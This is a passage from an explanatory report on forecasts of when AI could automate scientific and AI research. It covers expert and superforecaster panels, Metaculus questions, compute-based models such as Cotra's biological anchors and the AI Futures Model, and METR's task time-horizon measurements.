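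Even the Millennium question includes a delay. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has to accept the solution. It does so only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. For AI to count as having substantially assisted, five specialists would have to agree that its contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

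A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland put the chance at 2% and the median expert at 10%, which suggests that many experts either missed the rule or answered a looser question. The rule also affects the 2030 forecast, because a solution published in 2029 would come too late. OpenAI's claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, even if correct, can't count before late 2028.

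Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the median expert's. He gave a lot of weight to a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One expert on the panel instead cited the president of the Clay institute, who said a few months later that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Forecasters who follow the same rules can reach very different forecasts if they weigh such statements differently.

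They also disagreed about whether today's kind of AI can do original work. The optimists pointed out that mathematics has clear right answers and that scores on mathematics tests were rising fast. The sceptics thought the problems required new concepts, which they doubted language models could produce. The median expert predicted that 50% of panelists would regard AI's limited ability to generalise to new situations as a serious weakness at the end of 2030, but that only 20% would say the same of its memory. These are also expected vote shares, but they suggest that the experts doubt AI's ability to handle unfamiliar problems more than its ability to remember its work.

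### A definition of threefold acceleration

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to define a speed-up in AI progress precisely enough to forecast. In a pilot survey around the time of GPT-5's release in 2025, they asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether progress would become three times as fast.

The pilot measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Forecasters imagine using an older model's algorithms to train a model as good as a newer one, after spending about three months adapting those algorithms to the larger scale. The increase in effective compute is how many times the older model's computing power this would take. If developers double the computing power and find algorithms that need only half as much for the same result,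 effective compute rises fourfold.

The question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would multiply by at least as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. In the terms of the compression factor:

6 years of progress at the old pace ÷ 2 years = 3

Because this growth compounds, tripling the pace means cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had grown fourfold a year, it would have multiplied by 4⁶, or 4,096, in six years. Reaching the same multiple in two years would require 64-fold growth each year.

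The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought a faster build-up of physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to accelerate.

They then answered again, assuming tests had shown that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. Both groups still thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 was unlikely.

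A single forecaster whose odds barely changed would either have expected that test result already or have considered it almost irrelevant. The same inference doesn't necessarily hold for a group's medians. With eight people, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their mind could shift it noticeably. METR calls the results only suggestive and says the experts were not a representative sample.

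The experts reacted more strongly to the assumption that a panel of specialists had agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, they considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Both groups would have learned little from AI succeeding on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027. For these forecasters, the best evidence of a coming acceleration would therefore be AI doing whole research jobs rather than scoring well on short tasks.

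The pilot covers AI progress, not all of science. The threefold acceleration it considers is well short of Amodei's tenfold and only has to last two years. Slow experiments could still hold back other sciences. The two groups disagreed even more about AI's effects on the wider world. The experts' median probabilities for extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year, were above 18%, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration of AI progress didn't close the gap.

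The deadline is also very near. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by 1 January 2027, so the forecast could fail even if the pace of AI progress tripled in 2028 and stayed at that level until 2035.

### Test scores that rose faster than forecast

Panelists have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example from LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

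That miss is less dramatic than it looks. A reader noted that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would have meant about two. The top four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to their combined total. Still, the experts had expected that level to take five years.

In an earlier study by the institute, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The superforecasters made this error despite their good record on world politics.

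In LEAP's eighth wave, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, according to the institute, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the increase the experts had expected by the end of the year had therefore occurred within 18 days of the survey opening.

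These cases aren't a full record of LEAP's accuracy, and the institute is more likely to write about striking misses than about accurate forecasts. They also all concern tests that a computer can run. Someone can underestimate AI's performance on those tests and still be right about AGI in 2050, if AI is much better at tests than at jobs. But the errors are all underestimates, which is a reason to think the panel's odds for 2035 are too low as well.

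How much higher the odds should be is a matter of judgement. An expert might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. If she decided that her waiting times were a third too long, she would move the 2039 date to about 2035. Her overall odds of AGI by 2035 would then be about 20%, instead of 14% or less, so it would still be unlikely even after this fairly large correction.

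### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts into a community estimate. Two of its questions are among the most widely quoted sources of AGI dates, and their criteria are much easier to meet than LEAP's.

A user called Anthony (2020) posed the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It requires a single software system that can pass a text-based Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the American SAT exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

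Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. The system must also answer exam questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a model car. The robot task makes this question harder but matters little for mathematics or software research. Neither question requires AI to discover anything.

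The table shows how the community's median dates have changed. The July 2026 figures come from Metaculus's own list of questions on AGI.

| Date of the estimate | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
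| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

In December 2024, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in about two years. In July 2026 they still expected it in about two years, even though AI had improved greatly. One possible reason is that the question requires somebody to run all the tests on a single system, and companies have little to gain from training their best model to play a 1984 video game. So users may be pushing the date back because nobody has run the tests, rather than because they think AI is less capable.

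The Metaculus community's forecast date for the first general AI moved back more than three years, from April 2030 in February 2025 to June 2033 in October, and then moved earlier again. These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in each forecast. The middle half of the community's probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038 in February, and from October 2028 to June 2045 in October.

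A median of October 2032 means the Metaculus community thinks the first general AI will more likely than not arrive by 2035. If the later end of the range is still about 2045, the chance by the end of 2035 is roughly 55 to 60%, compared with less than 20% for LEAP's AGI. The criteria could explain much of this difference, because a system could pass every Metaculus test and still fall far short of the top 10% of professionals in law, engineering or biology.

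The forecasters also differ, since Metaculus users choose to take part and may be more interested in AI, and more impressed by it, than the experts LEAP invites. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small copy of the question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, gave an expected year of 2036 under the same criteria. But that figure is an average, which a few bets on very late dates pull later than a median, so Metaculus and Manifold users may disagree less than the dates suggest.

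## Models that date capability from computing power

Models based on computing power include an explicit calculation, which panels such as LEAP don't require from their forecasters. These models assume that developers can train an AI that can do research once they have enough computing power, so a forecaster has to estimate how much is enough and when developers will have it. Sarma and colleagues report that the central dates from such models now fall in the 2030s. The first influential model, from 2020, gave a date of about 2050.

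### From a requirement to a probability

Modellers count computing power in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. OpenAI used about 10²³ of them to train GPT-3 in 2020. Developers can train bigger systems each year because they spend more, each dollar buys more computing, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Multiplying these three growth rates gives the growth of effective compute, the measure METR used to define a threefold acceleration.

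The amount of compute required is much harder to estimate. Forecasters usually give it a probability distribution spanning many powers of ten. The share of that distribution below the effective compute available in a given year is the probability that developers will have enough by then.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks that a machine scientist would need between 10² and 10¹² times the effective compute of the largest training run so far. She assigns a 10% probability to no amount being enough and spreads the other 90% evenly over the ten orders of magnitude in that range, so each gets 9%.

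If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will be 10⁴ times today's level by the end of 2030. That covers two of her ten steps, so the chance by then is 18%. The chance by 2035 depends on growth in the following five years:

| Yearly growth, 2031–2035 | Effective compute at the end of 2035 (2026 = 1) | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10⁹ | 63% |
| 3.2 times | 10^6.5 | 41% |
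| 1.6 times | 10⁵ | 27% |

Her guess about the requirement matters about as much. If she raised the whole range by a factor of 100, the 41% in the middle row would fall to 23%.

The result is the chance that enough computing power exists to train the system, which is slightly different from the chance that the system exists, because someone still has to decide to train it and find a way to do so.

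### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this procedure in a 2020 draft report. She estimated when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies, working together, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing power the training would take. She reasoned that some amount must be enough, since human brains exist, and tried to estimate how much had gone into producing a brain.

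Cotra counted it in several ways, which she called biological anchors. The table lists her estimates, which assume 2020 algorithms, as summarized by Epoch AI in 2022.

| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
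| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above far too low | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the number of operations one brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁷. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor is the number of operations performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

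The neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, estimate how much training a model would need if it did as much computing per second as a brain. That depends on the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This takes less than a second for predicting the next word but may take weeks for planning experiments. Cotra's short horizons run from a second to about 17 minutes, her medium ones to about 12 days and her long ones to about 32 years. The genome anchor assumes the same computing speed but only as many adjustable numbers in the model as there are bytes in the human genome.

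She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Cotra combined supply and requirement to estimate a chance of about 8% by 2030, 15% by 2036, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky summarised Cotra's report as implying more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, and said his own best guesses were similar. He was forecasting AI that could automate science, not AGI.

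In 2022 Cotra moved her dates earlier, to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model able to do almost anything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest of science. She also thought that AI could learn much of that work through training with short horizons.

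In February 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the early 2030s would probably bring AI that is better than any human expert at every task done remotely by computer. This is a stricter definition than the one she used in 2022, so her views have changed by more than the difference between the forecast dates. They may still be changing, because in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she wrote that her software-engineering forecasts from that January already looked much too conservative.

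### The number that was most wrong

The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error in Cotra's 2020 forecast to her estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 3. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, where the easy improvements may already have been made, and then assumed slightly slower progress for a transformative model. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

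According to the post, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year in Epoch's data. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10¹¹ times GPT-3's training run. Developers would reach it in about 21 years at the slower rate, by 2041, and in 11 years at the faster rate, by 2031. Cotra's full model gave later dates than these because it included higher anchors and ceilings on growth.

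An error in the growth rate compounds, so it can shift the forecast date more than an error in the estimated computing requirement. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, a 100-fold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years.

With the corrected growth rate, the old model gives a date of 2031, which agrees with many current forecasts, but agreement between forecasts can't confirm any of them before the event.

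### Adding automation and investment

Cotra's model left out AI's contribution to AI research. Davidson, whose semi-informative priors deliberately ignored the state of AI, included this contribution in his 2023 Full Takeoff Model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own model, describes how Davidson's model works in its post *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Davidson divided the work of improving AI software and hardware into many tasks. He used Cotra's anchors to set the effective compute needed to automate all of them, and estimated how much less would automate the first 20%. In his model, as AI takes over tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, so AI can automate the remaining tasks sooner.

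The size of that gap determines how long partial automation lasts. Suppose full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Developers would need 7.2 years to close the gap if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and 3.9 years if it grew 10.7-fold. If help from AI raised the growth rate to 30-fold a year, they would need 2.7 years.

Davidson counted a task as soon as AI could readily do it, meaning that organisations would profit from handing it over and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Tasks count even if companies haven't yet handed them over, so the date when his count reaches 100% is close to a capability date. The model treats actual use separately. AI that can do a research task speeds up research only if developers have the computing power to run it, and experiments need the same chips.

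The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's original settings gave a median date of 2040 for AGI, while Astral Codex Ten reports 2043. John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch's newer data and got 2030.

Epoch's GATE model adds the rest of the economy. Users of Davidson's model largely set how fast spending grows, whereas GATE derives it from investors' choices. As AI takes over tasks, output rises, and investors divide it between consumption and further spending on chips, training and research. Higher expected returns attract more investment, but spending can't jump at once because building data centres and chip factories quickly costs more. With the model's median settings, AGI arrives in 2034.

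This approach explains investment within the model instead of treating it as an outside trend, but it assumes that investors can foresee how profitable AI will be. Real investors may spend too little because they doubt the forecasts or become too cautious after a bad year.

### The AI Futures Model

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had earlier written *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. Their newer model replaces the brain with measured trends in AI performance as the guide to how much effective compute is enough. It follows AI research through these milestones:

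| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, with judgement equal to the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median one |
| Top-Human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
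| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice their lead over the median professional |

The expert-dominating AI is the milestone that most closely matches compressed science. It is also one of those the modellers trust least, because they convert skill at AI research into general ability very roughly.

The inputs are the leading project's computing power for training and for experiments, the size of its human staff, how much of the coding AI can do, and how good AI is at "research taste". Taste means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, better coding soon stops helping because there aren't enough chips to run the experiments. Further acceleration then depends mostly on better taste, which gets more out of each experiment. The modellers run many simulations with different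 settings and estimate probabilities from the spread of results.

The December 2025 version used METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete to set the arrival date of the Automated Coder. With Lifland's settings, the median was late 2030. His own forecast was later, mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. Kokotajlo's median was about 2029, and he gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

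Lifland also gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. Multiplying this by his 50% chance that the coder arrives by mid-2032 gives a 30% chance of superintelligence by mid-2035, if the two are independent. The actual chance should be higher, because the coder could arrive after mid-2032 and superintelligence follow in less than three years, and because early arrival and fast follow-up tend to go together in the model. The median LEAP expert gave a chance below 20% by 2035 for a much weaker system, although that system also had to be on the market.

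The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead, moved the dates slightly earlier and made larger changes to the method. It added two ways of estimating when coding will be automated. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. Each author can weight the methods differently, but the team favours uplift.

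A simplified version uses three numbers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, meaning that programmers work twice as fast. An uplift of 1 would mean no help, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one, which he thought was doubling every five months. He expected the Automated Coder to arrive when uplift reached 20. Uplift minus one would then have grown from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

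The evidence for those numbers is thin. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Staff at Anthropic reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. With a starting value of 1.2 and a doubling time of ten months, the same calculation gives early 2032. Both results are well before 2035, but they are estimates of when human coding ends at an AI company, and a machine scientist has to do much more than write code.

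In Halstead's August forecast, the model with his settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

All the August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The modellers admit that they had not been clear about this before and that some of them had made different assumptions, so the December figures aren't strictly comparable.

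An overall probability has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of serious restrictions, and that these would cut the chance of an Automated Coder by 2035 from 80% to 50%, the overall figure is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. These models rely on AI progress depending on chips. That dependence also gives governments a plausible way to restrict AI, because a few very expensive factories make the most advanced chips.

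### Why the years after 2030 matter

The rapid growth in computing power has to slow at some point, probably before 2035. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI discussed the limits in a 2025 podcast. Computing power in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, partly because the runs were getting longer. Edelman expected them to stop getting longer, since a company that starts later can train on better chips with better algorithms, and a very long run delays the product. Computing power would then grow 2.5 to 3 times a year.

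They still expected someone to carry out a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, a thousand times larger than the largest run at the time. That requires training compute to grow about fourfold a year for five years, which is faster than Edelman's rate. Companies could go faster for a while by using whole data centres for single runs, but only until they ran out of unused capacity.

Money also limits how fast training runs can grow. The AI Futures Project estimated at the end of 2025 that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031, about as much as the whole world economy produces. Unless AI becomes most of the economy by the early 2030s, revenue growth will slow sharply, and so will growth in the money available for bigger training runs.

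The supply of chips and electricity limits how fast training runs can grow. If a training run uses a thousand times as much computing while chips do five times as much computing per unit of energy, a run of the same length needs 200 times the power. Growth on that scale requires new power stations and chip factories, which take years to build.

If spending levelled off in 2030, training runs would keep growing only because computing got cheaper. If prices halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumes, the largest run would be four times as big by 2035. Growth of 3.6 times a year would instead make it about 600 times as big. Algorithms could keep improving, but researchers test new ones by running experiments on the same limited supply of chips.

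The forecasts reflect this. Cotra's 2022 figures add 3.3 percentage points a year from 2030 to 2036 but only 1 point a year in the 2040s. Halstead's figures imply that, if the Automated Coder hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving is roughly 24% a year before 2030 and about 13% a year from then until 2035. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt extrapolates that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability four years later, but he distrusts the result partly because growth in computing power will probably be slowing by then.

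If developers have passed through the years of fastest growth by 2035 and still have no system able to do a scientist's work, the main argument for expecting one soon will have weakened. In the bottom row of the first table, the forecaster's probability rises by only 1.8 percentage points a year after 2030, so it wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2040s.

AI could also ease these limits before they take effect. In most of the AI Futures Model's simulations, the majority of progress towards AGI comes from software, and the model leaves out AI's possible help in designing and making chips. Lifland and Halstead both shortened the later stages of their forecasts for that reason. This help would have to come early, though, because a factory designed with AI in 2032 would still take time to build.

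### How much of this is guesswork

Critics object that nobody has shown that any of Cotra's anchors is the right one. A brain and a neural network may learn so differently that the operations in one give no information about the other. Astral Codex Ten replies that the choice of anchor barely mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result.

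That answers the complaint that strange anchors distorted the average, but the true figure could still lie outside the whole range. Karnofsky takes this possibility more seriously. AI may need some ability that trial-and-error training can't produce at any scale, or developers may have no practical way to give a model enough attempts at the task. Getting enough attempts is a particular problem in experimental science, where one attempt can take months. He replies that a forecast running to 2100 would fail only if researchers went decades without finding the missing breakthrough, despite plentiful money and talent. For a forecast ending in 2035, nine years without it would be enough.

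Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that a new way of building AI would make the calculation irrelevant. Such a discovery could bring the date forward, so his argument supports wider uncertainty rather than later dates. As of 2026, Astral Codex Ten finds no change on that scale, and progress has continued to follow computing power fairly predictably.

The AI Futures Project tried to use a measurable benchmark instead of the brain, but it still has to guess what value marks a milestone. Kokotajlo wondered whether the ability to do month-long tasks would be enough or whether the figure should be 100 years. The forecast also depends on the assumed growth curve. In December 2025, replacing his accelerating trend with a steady exponential moved his date for the Automated Coder from about 2029 to 2034. Using the faster growth seen since 2024 brought the date forward to 2030.

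He is somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date in August, even though he had guessed the settings without calculating the result. This agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent studies would provide, because the same person chose the settings and all the methods feed into one model with one projection of computing power. The update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simplified model before choosing his uplift settings.

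Forecasters can choose settings that suit their own views. One forecaster replaced each value in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own best guess and got a median of about 2030 instead of 2050. The modellers reply that they publish their settings, so a critic can see which one causes a disagreement and change it, whereas intuitive forecasts rely on the same guesses without stating them.

That argument supports writing the model down more than it supports trusting its output. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project's modelled date for a superhuman coder moved three to five years later, mostly because the project corrected its model and not because AI had progressed more slowly than expected. The April model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements and the computing power needed for experiments, and it contained a bug. Outsiders could have found some of these problems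 earlier. Sarma and colleagues want people independent of the modellers and the AI companies to test such models as severely as scientists test climate models, and to compare the models' predictions with what happens.

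## Trends in measured performance

The AI Futures Project based its forecast of when its Automated Coder will arrive partly on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. A forecaster can also extend the trend in those measurements, without a model, until it reaches tasks as long as a research project. The extended trend reaches even demanding thresholds before 2035, so the dispute is mostly about whether success on METR's tasks carries over to science.

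### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, and a task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. For the other tasks, METR uses estimates or times from quality checks.

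METR then gives each AI model six attempts at every task and fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here, t is the length of the task and b is the steepness of the curve. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, which equals h × 4^(−1/b).

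In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, b is about 0.84, and the curve also gives lengths for stricter standards:

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
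| 99% | 4 minutes |

The last three rows are calculated from the curve, not measured. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. In answer to similar questions, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. The low bar matters less where failures can be caught quickly, as in mathematics with a proof checker, than in a field like chemistry, where discovering that a result was wrong may take a week.

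A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and AI usually finishes them several times faster. The odds of success are about even across tasks of that length, but not on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who knows it well would often be much faster.

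### The newest measurements

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results for earlier models. The last row of the table comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
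| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, so at six attempts each, a model's results on the longest tasks come from 30 attempts. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range equivalent to 15 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

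The last result comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a larger set of tasks. The added tasks are longer and more open-ended, and METR estimated rather than measured how long the longest would take people, probably because of the cost. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, timing three people on one month-long task would cost about $75,000, and on a year-long task $900,000.

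Faisal reports that the horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months. The increase from 16 hours for Mythos to a 40-hour week for Astra gives a rough check. It amounts to 1.3 doublings, which would take just over five months at four months per doubling and about nine months at seven. The two models are about six months apart, which fits the faster rate better, although Mythos's true horizon may have been well above 16 hours and the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

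### Extending the trend

The number of doublings needed is log₂(target ÷ starting value). The table starts in March 2026 with Mythos's two horizons and uses a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours. Four months is close to the recent doubling time, and seven months is METR's original estimate for the years from 2019.

| Target | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
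|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Working year, 50% | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Working month, 80% | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Working year, 80% | 9.3 | Spring 2029 | August 2031 |
| 100 working years, 80% | 16.0 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2035 |

The last target, the high figure that Kokotajlo considered for automating coding, would still be reached by the end of 2035. AI would also reach a time horizon of one working year at 50% success by then, unless the horizon doubled more slowly than once every 17 months on average. Modellers expect growth in computing power to slow around 2030, which could lengthen the doubling time, but at the recent pace most of these dates come before the slowdown.

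Several measures support the faster rate. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, horizons now double every 3.6 months, compared with every 7.6 months before 2024. The post attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewarded for right answers. It predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes a sizeable share of computing power and can't keep growing so quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's, and attributes it to models trained this way.

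Measuring AI progress by task length may have exaggerated some of the earlier growth. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' time horizons passed through this range between GPT-4 and o1. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length, which gives more reason to trust the growth measured since 2025, but there are too few long tasks to show whether this pattern continues for tasks that take weeks or months.

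AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 1.9 figure is a measured compression factor, but only for the test scores of one company's models.

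METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it calls this share very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think greater spending and other inputs explain much of it. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

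### From benchmark tasks to research

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes several differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real work. A computer has to be able to score every answer, which leaves little room for judgement. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph contains almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since programmers need many of the skills the tasks test, but laboratory scientists face all four difficulties that the tasks mostly leave out.

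METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several powers of ten. If AI's horizon in an experimental science is a thousandth of its horizon in software, it needs ten more doublings than software to reach any given length. AI's horizon in that science would then reach one working year, at 50% success, in late 2031 if it doubles every four months, but not until early 2036 if it doubles every seven. A gap that large between fields could therefore change the answer for 2035.

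The best evidence on real research comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its coding agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve fitted to each column gives a 50% horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 50%, of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of 19 months. If these trends continued, the 50% horizon would reach one month in spring 2029 and the 80% horizon would reach it in 2041.

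Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* emphasises the 80% time horizon. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, Naam puts this horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters predicted. Horizons projected from general benchmark scores are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

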